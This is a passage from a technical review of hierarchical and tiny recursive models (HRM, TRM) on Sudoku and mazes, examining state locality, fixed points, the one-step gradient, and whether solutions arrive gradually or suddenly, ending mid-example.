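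where $z[u]$ is a cell's vector in the normal run, $z'[u]$ is its vector in the disturbed run, and $N(v)$ is the neighbourhood. A score of 1 means that the whole effect stays nearby. On Sudoku the neighbourhood is the 3×3 box, so an effect spread evenly over the grid would score 9/81, or 0.111. On mazes it consists of the disturbed cell and the cells next to it along the route. The routes are more than 110 cells long, which puts the chance level at about 0.026.

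Miyanishi and Morimura used 50 mazes and 30 Sudokus, and disturbed the states in the last cycle of a segment. These are the average scores when they put noise into a state and measured the effect in the same state:

| | Chance level | $z_L$ | $z_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM on mazes | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.580 |
| TRM on Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| HRM on Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.371 | 0.374 |

On mazes, 58% of the effect of noise in TRM's $z_H$ stays within about three cells, while the effect of noise in $z_L$ spreads almost evenly along the route. One would expect the reverse if the high-level state coordinated the whole route within a cycle while the low-level state dealt with local details. In all six combinations of model and task, including those with ARC-AGI, noise in $z_H$ had at least as local an effect as noise in $z_L$, although on Sudoku the difference was small for TRM and negligible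 for HRM.

A change in $z_H$ can still spread widely over several cycles. The model adds $z_H$ to the input of every low-level update in the next cycle, so changing one cell of $z_H$ first changes the input at that cell. Self-attention then spreads the effect to other cells of $z_L$, and the next high-level update carries it back into $z_H$. When Miyanishi and Morimura measured how noise in TRM's $z_H$ affected $z_H$ across cycles on mazes, the score fell from 0.580 to 0.039, close to chance. They conclude that high-level updates write local information and that repeated cycles combine it into a larger structure.

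The experiment is evidence against the high-level update coordinating distant cells within a cycle, but it leaves open what $z_H$ contains, which could still be a global plan. For example, if $z_H$ stores a route by marking each cell as on or off the route, changing one mark may affect only that cell, even though the marks together describe the whole route.

The score also counts the disturbed cell as part of its own neighbourhood. Noise that stays in that cell therefore raises the score, even if the cell has no effect on its neighbours. This seems to explain much of the Sudoku result. When Miyanishi and Morimura left out the disturbed cell and sorted the others by their relation to it, cells in the same row, column or box were affected about as much as expected by chance. So the above-chance Sudoku scores are weak evidence that the model passes information between cells that the rules connect.

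Miyanishi and Morimura also tested much smaller disturbances, and the results complicate the comparison further. They calculated how sensitive each cell's updated vector is to tiny changes in its input cells, and what share of that sensitivity is to the same cell. In HRM, the low-level update was more local, with shares of 0.331 on mazes and 0.289 on Sudoku, against 0.225 and 0.205 for the high-level update. This fits the traditional picture of a broad high level and a detailed low level. In TRM on mazes, the order reversed, with 0.701 for the high-level update and 0.576 for the low-level one. Since 0.576 is fairly local, the near-chance score of 0.032 for TRM's $z_L$ must depend on the size of the disturbance or on how it travels through later updates. The locality score is also a ratio, so it can't distinguish a strong effect on the whole route from a weak, diluted one. Both measures show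 that the high-level update is local in TRM on mazes, but it is less certain that the low-level update is broad.

In one sense, $z_H$ does direct $z_L$. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* searched for the tiny change to TRM's combined states that would grow most over one segment on a hard Sudoku. In both versions of TRM, this change was almost entirely in $z_H$, but its effect was mainly in $z_L$. Of the squared size of the resulting change, $z_L$ accounted for 85% in the self-attention version and 65% in the MLP version. TRM's design makes such an influence likely, because $z_H$ enters six low-level updates before it changes. But a draft answer in $z_H$ would influence those updates just as directly as a plan would, because TRM needs its current draft in order to correct it.

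## Do the states settle at a fixed point?

HRM's gradient shortcut assumes that the hidden states come close to a fixed point, where the next update would change nothing.

### A fixed point in one variable

Suppose the whole state is a single number $z$, with the update

$$z \leftarrow 0.5\,z + \theta, \qquad \theta = 3.$$

Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and keeps approaching 6. At 6 the update gives $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$, so 6 is the fixed point. Starting from 10, the state goes to 8, 7 and 6.5. Each update halves the distance to 6 because the slope of the rule is 0.5. The residual, which is the size of the latest change, shrinks towards zero as the state settles.

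A fixed point is an attractor, meaning that nearby states move toward it, if the rule's slope is between −1 and 1. The rule $z \leftarrow 2z - 6$ also has a fixed point at 6, but a state that starts at 6.1 moves away to 6.2, 6.4 and 6.8. The rule $z \leftarrow -0.5z + 9$ overshoots each time (from 0 to 9, 4.5, 6.75) but still settles at 6.

On a Sudoku, each of HRM's states contains more than 40,000 numbers, so a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, takes the place of the slope. It describes how a small change in each number affects every number after the update. A state can therefore move towards a fixed point in some directions while moving away from it in others.

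### How HRM's states should settle

The example turns into a small model of HRM if the high-level state takes the place of $\theta$:

$$z_L \leftarrow 0.5\,z_L + z_H.$$

While $z_H$ stays at 3, the low-level state $z_L$ moves towards 6. If a high-level update changes $z_H$ to 4, its target becomes 8 and $z_L$ starts moving again. This is the hierarchical convergence that Wang and colleagues describe. In their plot, the high-level state also settles steadily over the whole run.

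HRM's usual cycle has only two low-level updates. In the example, two updates take $z_L$ from 0 to 4.5, three quarters of the way to the fixed point at 6. How close HRM itself gets to a fixed point depends on its Jacobian, which training determines.

### Where the one-step gradient comes from

Sending the gradient back through every update takes a lot of memory, which training can avoid if the state reaches a fixed point. In the example, $z^* = 0.5z^* + \theta$ gives $z^* = 2\theta$, so raising $\theta$ by 1 raises the fixed point by 2, whatever path the state took to get there.

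Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to HRM, using what they call an idealized version of its behaviour. In cycle $k$, the low-level state first reaches a fixed point $z_L^*$, and the high-level state then makes one update:

$$z_L^* = f_L(z_L^*,\, z_H^{k-1},\, \tilde{x}), \qquad z_H^k = f_H(z_H^{k-1},\, z_L^*).$$

They combine the whole cycle into one function $\mathcal{F}$ and suppose that repeated cycles bring the high-level state to a fixed point too:

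$$z_H^* = \mathcal{F}(z_H^*;\, \tilde{x}, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights. The next step is to differentiate both sides with respect to $\theta$. The weights affect the right-hand side directly, and also indirectly by moving $z_H^*$:

$$\frac{\partial z_H^*}{\partial \theta} = J\,\frac{\partial z_H^*}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial \theta}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
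\frac{\partial z_H^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The implicit function theorem guarantees this result if $\mathcal{F}$ is smooth and $I - J$ has an inverse. Computing the inverse is expensive, but one can write it as a series:

$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \dots$$

Each further term adds the influence that the weights had one cycle earlier. HRM keeps only the first term, $I$, which leaves

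$$\frac{\partial z_H^*}{\partial \theta} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Wang and colleagues make the same approximation for $z_L^*$, so HRM's gradient passes through only the last high-level update and the last low-level update.

In the one-variable example, the series is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and the one-step gradient is 1. If the slope were 0.9, the correct value would be 10 and the one-step gradient would still be 1. The one-step gradient is wrong only in size when there is one variable, but with many variables the missing terms can also change its direction.

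The derivation puts $z_H^*$ on both sides of the equation, which assumes a fixed point. In an unsettled run, the state that enters a cycle differs from the state that leaves it, so the two derivatives belong to different states and can't be combined. The equation for $z_L^*$ relies on the same assumption. Dropping the terms in $J$ is a separate approximation, and it can be poor even at an exact fixed point.

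The shortcut is still usable if the states haven't settled. It gives the correct direction for changing the last two updates, given the states they received, but leaves out how changing the earlier updates could have improved those states.

### Do the states settle in time for the shortcut?

Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that the states settle at a fixed point, because only four of a segment's six updates come before the assumed equilibrium, and just one of those four follows the first high-level update.

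Wang and colleagues' own plot shows the states still changing in a much longer run, with seven cycles of seven low-level updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the high-level residual stays well above zero at every step. The low-level residual comes closer to zero only after many cycles and is still large after the first low-level update of a cycle.

In HRM's training on Sudoku, more than half of all steps use the shortcut after only four updates, because training averages fewer than two segments per puzzle and every puzzle has a first segment. Each later segment continues from the states of the previous one, so the number of updates grows, reaching 94 by the last update pair of segment 16.

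TRM's accuracy on Sudoku drops from 87.4% to 56.5% when it is trained with the one-step gradient, which shows that the shortcut discards useful information. This doesn't directly test whether the states settle, because the shortcut drops the terms in $J$ whether or not they do. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried sending the gradient through only the last four of the cycle's seven updates, and found no benefit over using all seven.

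In another experiment, Jolicoeur-Martineau tried to make the assumption true by replacing TRM's updates with a method from deep equilibrium models, networks that define their output as a fixed point and use a solver to find it. Training became slower and the model did worse on new puzzles, which Jolicoeur-Martineau took as evidence that reaching a fixed point "is not essential".

Later models that enforce convergence do well, so the experiment doesn't show that convergence is harmful in general. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, train a network with 5 million parameters that solves 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme. They rewrite the recursive updates as differential equations and add training penalties that push the state towards a stable equilibrium. The model in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which also converges to a fixed point, has 27 million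 parameters and reaches 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard. Neither result isolates the effect of convergence. Es'kin and Smorkalov, for example, also add a penalty that keeps the representations of different puzzles apart. But the results suggest that settling at a fixed point is probably compatible with solving hard puzzles.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Whether the trained models settle when they solve puzzles is a matter for measurement, but "settling" can refer to three different properties:

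- **Settling at all:** the state stops moving, whatever grid it decodes to.
- **Staying at a correct answer:** once the model has the right grid, later segments don't change it.
- **Settling only at correct answers:** the state keeps moving for as long as the grid is wrong.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a rule could replace $z$ with $0.5z + 3$ when $z$ is zero or more and with $0.5z - 3$ when it is negative. The state always settles, at 6 if it starts at zero or above and at −6 if it starts below zero. If 6 is the correct answer, a state that reaches it stays there, but a state that starts below zero settles at a wrong answer. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that decode to wrong solutions spurious fixed points.

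A model can also keep a correct grid while its state continues to move, because the output layer ignores most directions in the state.

The derivation of the one-step gradient requires only that the state settles at a fixed point. Some newer models also depend on where it settles. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), described in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026), stops computing when its state stops changing, which is safe only if the state never settles at a wrong answer.

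### Why a constant norm is weak evidence

Ge and colleagues published traces of HRM's output norm over 16 segments for ten of its best Sudoku runs and ten random ones. The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In all 14 runs that ended with a solved puzzle, the norm was 58.8 once the grid was correct and stayed there. In the six unsolved runs, it kept fluctuating between 55.9 and 61.5.

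A state that has reached a fixed point produces the same output every time, so its norm must be constant. But a constant norm doesn't show that the state has reached a fixed point, because different vectors can have the same length, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do. In the traces, the solved puzzles have different solutions but the same norm, so the output could change from one finished grid to another without any change in the norm.

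A norm of 58.8 doesn't identify a correct answer either. One of the random puzzles had that norm after the fifth segment, when only 77% of its cells were right. The norm then fell to 55.7, and HRM didn't solve the puzzle until the eleventh segment. The traces show that something in the output stabilises when HRM solves a Sudoku, but measuring how far the state moves is a better test of whether it settles.

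### How far the states move

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* measured this on 200 Sudokus, of which HRM solved 93. On solved puzzles, the change in $z_H$ per segment fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, and successive states pointed in almost exactly the same direction. On failed puzzles, the state kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang averaged $z_H$ over cells before measuring it, so opposite changes in different cells could cancel out. Even so, these measurements are much better evidence of settling than a norm, and they fit the idea that HRM settles when it solves a Sudoku.

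*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* measured the full states of TRM, without averaging over cells, on 1,000 Sudokus from the hardest part of the test set. By segment 16, the self-attention version had solved 592 of them, and its low-level state on those puzzles was changing by a median of 2.5% of its length per segment. The median was 76% on the puzzles it solved only later. When the same model ran on to segment 512, it solved another 283 puzzles, and its states slowed down on these too. Its states kept changing on the 125 puzzles it never solved.

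TRM also nearly always settled on these Sudokus once it found the solution. The self-attention version solved 875 and never lost the correct answer on 859 of them. It temporarily lost the answer on the other 16 but had recovered them all by segment 512. The MLP version solved 919 and never lost a correct answer. The usual limit of 16 segments stops many runs before they settle.

The researchers also estimated how much a tiny disturbance grows or shrinks over one segment. They call this the gain, and it corresponds to the slope in the one-variable example. The figures below are medians over 50 puzzles in each group for the self-attention version.

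| | Solved by segment 16 | Solved later | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain along the state's own path, segment 16 | 0.83 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Gain along the state's own path, segment 512 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| Largest gain in any direction, segment 512 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 316.9 |

Once TRM has solved a puzzle, disturbances along the state's path shrink. On unsolved puzzles they usually grow, so most of these runs have not settled at a wrong answer. Some may have, because disturbances shrank (the gain was below 1) in 30% of the unsolved cases at segment 512.

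The last row of the table seems to contradict the idea that solved states are stable, since some disturbance can still grow 27-fold in one segment. But a disturbance can grow at first and then die out. Consider two numbers with the rules

$$a \leftarrow 0.5a + 10b, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.5b.$$

Both numbers eventually approach zero, but $a$ can grow first. If $a$ starts at 0 and $b$ at 1, $a$ rises to 10 after one update and is down to about 0.2 after ten. The self-attention TRM behaves somewhat like this, though the researchers didn't test whether the mechanism is the same. After 16 segments, its fastest-growing disturbance had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. In the MLP version, the fastest-growing disturbance was still 1.91 times its original size, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74, so it's unclear whether it would eventually disappear. Random disturbances in that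 version did shrink.

The one-step gradient drops every term that contains the Jacobian, which could lose a lot if the Jacobian can amplify some changes 27-fold. That measurement comes from a TRM trained without this shortcut and covers a whole segment rather than one cycle, so HRM's Jacobian may be different.

### Why a solved state can take so long to stop

Park and Rusch found that when HRM's state is close to fixed points that decode to solutions, it spirals in towards them instead of heading straight for them. In the one-variable example, the rule with a slope of −0.5 produces similar overshooting, but back and forth along a line.

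The slowest part of this motion limits how quickly the parts it feeds into can settle. A component that halves at each update falls below 1% of its original size in seven updates, while one that loses a tenth of its size each time takes 44.

Park and Rusch tested this by taking a state near a solution, halving or removing only its slow oscillating component, and then letting the model run normally. In both HRM and FPRM, the effects on the rest of the state and on the settling time closely matched the predictions from the Jacobian. In FPRM, removing the component made the state settle sooner without changing the decoded answer. But accuracy fell when they kept suppressing a similar oscillation before FPRM had settled on an answer, so some of this motion seems to help solve the puzzle.

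This is the most direct evidence that HRM has real fixed points at some solutions. Park and Rusch focused on cases where the oscillating component was the slowest, so their results don't show how common such spirals are. They do show why movement after a solution need not mean that the model is still working on the puzzle.

### Failures on almost finished Sudokus

Ren and Liu found that on hard test Sudokus, HRM's output stopped changing once it was correct. They then gave the same model puzzles that should have been far easier, made by erasing one row, or just one cell, from complete grids.

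HRM stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. In one example with an empty row, it had the correct answer after the first two segments and then changed it to a wrong one. In rarer cases it never found the solution, even when only one cell was empty.

Ren and Liu attribute this to HRM's training. The training puzzles are all extremely hard, and HRM never gets an almost finished one as input, yet it has to produce the complete solution after every segment. Late in training, once HRM is fairly good, its earlier segments can produce partial solutions for later ones to finish, but nobody controls how much practice this provides. Ren and Liu compare HRM's training to training a diffusion model on only the noisiest images and the clean ones.

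Their explanation combines two situations that may need separating. When HRM has solved a hard Sudoku, $z_H$ contains the finished grid, but the puzzle input $\tilde{x}$ still has only the original clues, often about 25. A puzzle with one empty cell has 80 clues in the input, and HRM has never encountered an input like that. The unfamiliar input could therefore cause the failures, even if HRM is stable around solutions to the kind of puzzle it was trained on. This would also explain why it sometimes fails from the first segment, before there is any correct answer to keep. One could test this by giving HRM a hard puzzle as input and setting its states close to the solution.

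To fix these problems, Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the empty cells filled in. This eliminated the failures on very easy puzzles and the drift away from correct answers. The hidden states also began to follow nearly identical paths for different puzzles with the same cells erased.

Accuracy on the hard test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Since HRM already kept its correct answers on those puzzles, the gain must come mainly from finding solutions it had previously missed. Training on easier puzzles seems to have helped it solve hard ones, and poor stability at the solution did not limit its score on Sudoku-Extreme.

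These experiments don't show whether TRM has the same weakness. Its states moved very little by the end on the easier Sudoku-Bench puzzles, but even those puzzles have 46 to 58 empty cells. TRM also trains without passing gradients between segments, so if Ren and Liu's explanation is right, it might fail on a puzzle with one empty cell too.

### Instability and settling on mazes

On mazes, Ren and Liu found that HRM usually reaches the solution within the first few segments or not at all. They report that most failed runs were unstable late in the run, and they consider this instability the main cause of failure. False attractors, states that hold HRM at a wrong answer, were less common than on Sudoku.

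Some of this apparent instability may come from the scoring, which accepts only a single path. Checking whether each changed route is still a shortest path would show how often HRM really loses a solution.

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* found much less of this in a self-attention TRM. Of 1,000 mazes, TRM matched the stored route at some point on 806 and still matched it after segment 16 on 788. On some of the other 18, it could also have switched to an equally good route.

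The same experiment shows that TRM's state can come almost completely to rest at a wrong answer on mazes, a valid route that isn't the shortest. The researchers repeated the runs with higher numerical precision, because rounding errors had made such small movements hard to measure. By segment 16, the low-level state was changing by a median of about one part in 700,000 per segment on mazes where TRM matched the stored route, compared with about one part in 240,000 on 191 other mazes where it had found a valid route that didn't match. Of those 191 routes, 116 were longer than necessary, by about two cells on average. A rule that stopped the model whenever its state stopped moving could therefore end the run on a route that isn't the shortest.

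## Does the answer to a single puzzle improve gradually or suddenly?

If HRM refines a draft, each segment should leave fewer mistakes than the one before. Ren and Liu looked for this pattern in HRM's loss on test Sudokus. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and it shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct symbol in each cell. Averaged over the test puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from segment to segment, and the drop per segment grows as training goes on. On a single puzzle, however, the loss drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays roughly flat for many segments, and then either remains there or falls to zero within very few segments.

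Ren and Liu call the final drop "grokking". Researchers normally use this word when a network in training suddenly starts to solve new examples, long after it has memorised the ones it was trained on. Here the weights stay fixed and only the hidden states change. Ren and Liu conclude that the segments don't refine the answer cumulatively, which contradicts Jolicoeur-Martineau's account. It also contradicts *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, which describes HRM's work on Sudoku as gradual refinement. But that description relies largely on curves averaged over hundreds of puzzles, which can be smooth even if the answer to each puzzle improves suddenly.

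### How jumps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model solves 5% of the remaining puzzles at each segment, and each solution appears all at once. After $k$ segments it has solved a share of $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 19% after 4 segments, 34% after 8 and 56% after 16. The curve rises smoothly although no single puzzle ever improves by degrees. (These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of HRM.)

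Averaging hides jumps in cell accuracy too. If 5% of the unsolved grids are solved at each segment and the rest stay at 70% of cells right, the average cell accuracy after $k$ segments is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.95^k$. It rises from 70% at the start to 76% after 4 segments, 80% after 8 and 87% after 16. A model that corrected 5% of the remaining mistakes in every grid at each segment would produce the same curve, but after 16 segments it would still have about 11 wrong cells in each Sudoku and would have solved none.

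Real models don't solve puzzles at a constant rate. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, the self-attention TRM solved 592 of 1,000 hard Sudokus in its first 16 segments, or about 5.4% of the remaining puzzles per segment. In the next 16 segments it solved 68 of the other 408, or about 1.1% per segment. The average curve therefore flattens, as it would if each draft improved quickly at first and slowly later. Only the paths of single puzzles can show whether their answers improve gradually or suddenly.

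### Four kinds of path

Ren and Liu plotted how $z_H$ moves from segment to segment on single Sudokus, and sorted the paths into four kinds:

- **Trivial success:** the model finds the solution in the first few segments and stays there.
- **Non-trivial success:** the state lingers around one point for quite a few segments, leaps away in a new direction and reaches the solution immediately afterwards.
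- **Trivial failure:** the state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- **Non-trivial failure:** the state settles at a fixed point, but the grid there is wrong.

Of the kinds of solving attempt Ren and Liu describe, only non-trivial success has a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. They illustrate each kind with an example but don't count how often it occurs, so their scheme doesn't establish that a typical solved Sudoku involves a jump. They attribute the plateau to misleading fixed points, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

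Whether solving a puzzle counts as a trivial or non-trivial success may also depend on the model's starting state. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, varied the starting state of related recursive models while keeping the puzzle the same. Two runs from almost the same start could reach the same solution, one directly and the other after a long stay near a state that decoded to a nearly correct grid.

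### What the plots leave out

Ren and Liu's plots reduce each state from more than 40,000 numbers to two, its positions along the first two principal components. The first component is the direction along which the recorded states vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. The plots leave out variation in all other directions.

This kind of projection can shorten the distance between two states but can't lengthen it. For example, the states (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) are four units apart, but they land on the same point if the plot leaves out the third number. A leap in the plot is therefore a real leap, while a state that seems to hover or stop may be moving in directions that the plot omits. The plots are better evidence for the leap in non-trivial success than for the standstill in non-trivial failure. Confirming the standstill requires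 measuring the full state.

Rodrigues and Kang projected HRM's $z_H$ for 200 Sudokus onto two components, which left out 43% of the variation. In their plot, the solved puzzles end in a compact cluster and the failed ones stay scattered. But they averaged $z_H$ over the cells before projecting it, and every solved Sudoku contains nine of each digit. If $z_H$ represents each digit in roughly the same way in every cell, the average is nearly the same for all correct solutions, even though the full states differ. The solved puzzles may therefore cluster partly because their grids have the right number of each digit.

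Ren and Liu also say that the leap is orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier movement. In a space with 40,000 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the angle is weak evidence of a change of course and adds little to the fact that the state leaps.

The backgrounds of such plots also need careful reading. Ren and Liu colour theirs by loss, so the path seems to cross hills and valleys. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) similarly plots TRM solving one Sudoku, and explains that the background was interpolated between observed states. The background between those states is therefore an estimate, and the model may never encounter states like the ones it represents.

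### Cell accuracy on twenty Sudokus

Cell accuracy can test this without any projection. Ge and colleagues reported it after each segment for the same ten best and ten random Sudoku runs whose output norms they traced. HRM solved all ten of the best runs and four of the random ones. The table shows six of the twenty runs.

| Run | Sample | Percentage of cells right after each segment |
|---|---|---|
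| Solved at segment 4 | Best | 75, 86, 93, 100 |
| Solved at segment 8 | Best | 72, 73, 73, 77, 89, 90, 94, 100 |
| Solved at segment 9 | Best | 72, 78, 77, 78, 67, 70, 78, 84, 100 |
| Solved at segment 11 | Random | 60, 73, 79, 80, 77, 75, 75, 80, 77, 88, 100 |
| Solved at segment 16 | Best | 67, 74, 77, 81, 72, 80, 81, 83, 81, 81, 79, 78, 86, 86, 95, 100 |
| Never solved | Random | 58, 60, 60, 56, 56, 56, 53, 60, 54, 53, 60, 58, 53, 57, 58, 57 |

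The clues raise all these percentages, because HRM only has to copy them. If a puzzle has 25 clues and HRM copies them all correctly, a cell accuracy of 57% means it has filled in only 38% of the empty cells correctly. An accuracy of 84% corresponds to 77% of the empty cells, and 94% to 91%. Changes in accuracy on the empty cells are therefore about 45% larger than the changes shown in the table.

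The nine-segment run comes closest to Ren and Liu's description. Its accuracy stays between 67% and 84% for eight segments, and the ninth corrects the last 13 or so cells at once, though accuracy had been rising for three segments before that jump. In the eight-segment run, HRM makes little progress for four segments, then improves over the next four until it solves the puzzle.

Only four of the 14 solved runs took more than five segments, and the table includes all four. Each makes little overall progress for at least four segments, then finishes in one to four more. This supports a plateau followed by a fairly quick finish, but not the stronger claim in Ren and Liu's introduction that the error typically drops to zero in one step.

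HRM solved the other ten puzzles within five segments, before a long plateau could develop. Some of these runs look like gradual refinement, such as one that goes from 75% to 86%, 93% and 100%, and another that goes from 72% to 84%, 91% and 100%. Under Ren and Liu's scheme, these are trivial successes, which they explain by saying that the state is close to the solution early on. But about 20 cells were still wrong after the first segment in each run, and HRM took three more segments to correct them. The quick runs therefore give some support to the description of HRM as improving steadily, while the slower ones support the description of a plateau followed by a late finish.

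The unsolved runs are harder to reconcile with refinement. In these six runs, accuracy changed by between −6 and +10 percentage points from the first segment to the last, and in two of them it never rose above 63%. If each segment reliably improved the draft it received, these grids should have got better too. HRM kept changing them, but it made about one new mistake for every mistake it corrected.

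The ten random runs also show the averaging effect on real data. Their average cell accuracy rises smoothly, from 64.5% after the first segment to 73.1% after the fourth, 76.1% after the eighth and 76.4% after the last. Almost all of this gain comes from the four puzzles that HRM solved, which contribute 10.8 of the 11.9 points. The average for the six unsolved puzzles rises from 59% to 65% in the second segment and then falls back to 61%.

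Twenty runs are too few to show how common each pattern is, and Ge and colleagues picked half of them because they performed well. Cell accuracy is also a coarse measure. If the model raises the probability of the correct digit from 10% to 45% but a wrong digit still has 55%, the decoded grid stays the same. Accuracy could miss steady progress until the correct digit becomes the most probable one in many cells at once. Ren and Liu's curves make this less likely, because they show that the loss, which changes with the probability of the correct digit, also stays flat. The best test would be to plot the loss for a few hundred random puzzles, aligned by the segment in which HRM solves each one.

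### The hidden state when a puzzle is solved

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* lined up its TRM runs in this way, but measured how far the states moved rather than the loss. Among the 283 Sudokus that the self-attention version solved only after segment 16, $z_H$ changed by a median of 88% of its length in the segment that produced the solution, compared with 24% in the segment before. Since TRM keeps the length of the state nearly constant, these changes are rotations of about 52 and 14 degrees.

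The movement doesn't build up beforehand. In the MLP version, the average movement of $z_L$ was practically the same in the last eight segments before the solution as in the eight before those. In this version too, the movement of $z_H$ jumped in the solving segment, by 51 percentage points. These results cover hundreds of puzzles and don't depend on a two-dimensional projection, so they are much stronger evidence of a sudden change than the selected HRM runs.

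These results leave two kinds of gradual progress possible. First, a state could approach the solution at a steady speed, which measuring speed alone would not reveal. Measuring the state's distance from its final position after each segment would test this. Second, progress could be gradual within the solving segment, which contains 21 network calls and three high-level updates. One crucial digit may settle a dozen others by ordinary deduction, and TRM could fill those in one after another and still finish within a segment.

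The size of the jump may partly depend on how many cells change. If $z_H$ encodes the digits, correcting a dozen cells should move it further than swapping two. Earlier segments that change the grid move $z_H$ much less, but they may also change fewer cells. Comparing segments that change the same number of cells would show whether solving a puzzle involves anything more than a large correction.

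TRM's quick and slow solutions end in much the same way. When runs were aligned by the segment in which the puzzle was solved, the curves for puzzles solved within 16 segments and for those solved later nearly coincided. The runs differed mainly in how long they took. Half of the late solutions in the self-attention version took more than 62 segments, while three quarters of the 744 puzzles that the MLP version solved within the usual limit took no more than six. Long plateaus are therefore common among the hardest cases, but most puzzles that the MLP version solves within the usual limit are solved without one.

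### Mazes, easy Sudokus and hard ones

In Miyanishi and Morimura's curves, the main change comes early on mazes, while on Sudoku the hidden states settle over several segments. The ARC-AGI curves have no single sharp drop. The halting head's estimates follow the same pattern.

These curves are averages, so the slow decline on Sudoku could come from puzzles that each settle quickly but at different segments. The average is more informative on mazes, because most runs change at the same time. HRM's share of valid paths jumps by 64 percentage points in the second segment, so its output must change on most mazes then. TRM is similar. Its self-attention version had matched the stored route on 790 of 1,000 mazes by the second segment, 800 by the third, and 806 by the sixteenth and last.

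The answer also changes suddenly on mazes, but it does so early and without the long plateau that precedes the late jump on Sudoku. Ren and Liu report hardly any non-trivial success on mazes. The hidden states also follow a simpler course. Rodrigues and Kang analyzed 300 mazes and found that one component captures 70.6% of the variation in the cell-averaged $z_H$ and two capture 88.3%, so a two-dimensional plot loses much less of the variation than it does on Sudoku. They describe the process as one dominant correction followed by small adjustments. That correction may be small, because a single missing cell makes a path invalid, and a draft that was nearly right after the first segment could become valid with very few changes.

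Sudoku doesn't always take long either. On the 100 easier puzzles from Sudoku-Bench, the MLP version of TRM came within 1% of its final average accuracy on the empty cells after two segments, and the self-attention version did so after six. Most of these runs resemble the runs that solved hard Sudokus early. The long waits therefore seem to depend on how hard the puzzle is for the model, as well as on whether it is a maze or a Sudoku.

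But the puzzles that are hard for the models differ from those that are hard for a search program. Among the 1,000 hard Sudokus, the search program tdoku needed a median of 27 backtracks on those that the self-attention TRM solved within 16 segments, 24 on those it solved later, and 20 on those it never solved. Among the puzzles the TRM did solve, it tended to solve those with more backtracks very slightly earlier. All these puzzles come from one list of exceptionally hard Sudokus, so a wider range of difficulty might show a clearer relationship. Within this set, though, the TRM's extra segments don't behave like the extra steps of a search such as tdoku's, which would take longer on puzzles with more dead ends.

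## Are the models guessing?

Ren and Liu observed long plateaus and sudden solutions, and concluded that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. In their account, the hidden state moves to the first fixed point it encounters, usually the one nearest its starting point, whether or not the grid there is correct. If the grid is correct, HRM has solved the puzzle within a few segments, but if it is wrong, the state stays nearby, either temporarily or permanently. On this view, the outer loop mostly gives HRM more chances to reach a correct fixed point and does little to correct a draft solution.

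They offer three observations in support. Most segments in a slow run make no real progress. Once the state is near the right point, HRM needs only one or two segments to finish. HRM also does much better when it gets several attempts at the same puzzle, whereas they would expect a careful reasoner to gain little from trying again.

### Two rival attractors

Ren and Liu illustrate the second observation with a Sudoku that HRM solved only after a long delay. They started HRM from many states on the plane of the run's first two principal components and recorded where the first update moved each state and how soon HRM reached the solution. Two points on the plane attracted nearby states. One decodes to the solution, and the other, a false attractor, decodes to a wrong grid.

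A clear boundary runs between the two points, and each state moves towards the point on its side. The earlier one-variable rule with fixed points at 6 and −6 behaves the same way, with its boundary at zero. HRM found the solution in one or two segments from the correct side, but from the wrong side it either took many segments, with the number varying widely, or never found it. Ren and Liu report that such pairs of points are very common among the Sudokus HRM solves late.

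"Attractor" is too strong a word for some of these false points. HRM's updates are deterministic, so a state drawn into a true attractor can never leave. HRM's normal run did leave in this example, so the false point must either have at least one direction in which states can escape or be a region where the state moves slowly without stopping. The map shows only two of more than 40,000 dimensions, so it could easily miss a direction of escape.

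The quick finish from the correct side of the boundary is also weaker evidence of guessing than it seems. On Sudoku the high-level state holds the digits, so a state close to the correct point already contains most of the solution. HRM's usual starting vectors contain no information about the clues, so the network must reach the correct side by processing the clues, and the map doesn't show how it does that.

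### How a wrong grid can hold the state

Ren and Liu suggest that HRM's updates may behave as if they were reducing the number of broken rules. They measure this with a conflict count,

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(\text{count}(d,u) - 1,\; 0\big),$$

where $u$ runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes of the decoded grid $\hat{y}$, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is how often the digit $d$ appears in $u$. A row with two 5s adds 1 to the count, and a row with three 5s adds 2. The count is zero only if the grid obeys all the rules.

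A small Sudoku with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes shows how a solver can get stuck. The grid on the right is the solution with the first two digits of the top row swapped:

$$
\begin{array}{cc|cc}
1&2&3&4\\
3&4&1&2\\
\hline
2&1&4&3\\
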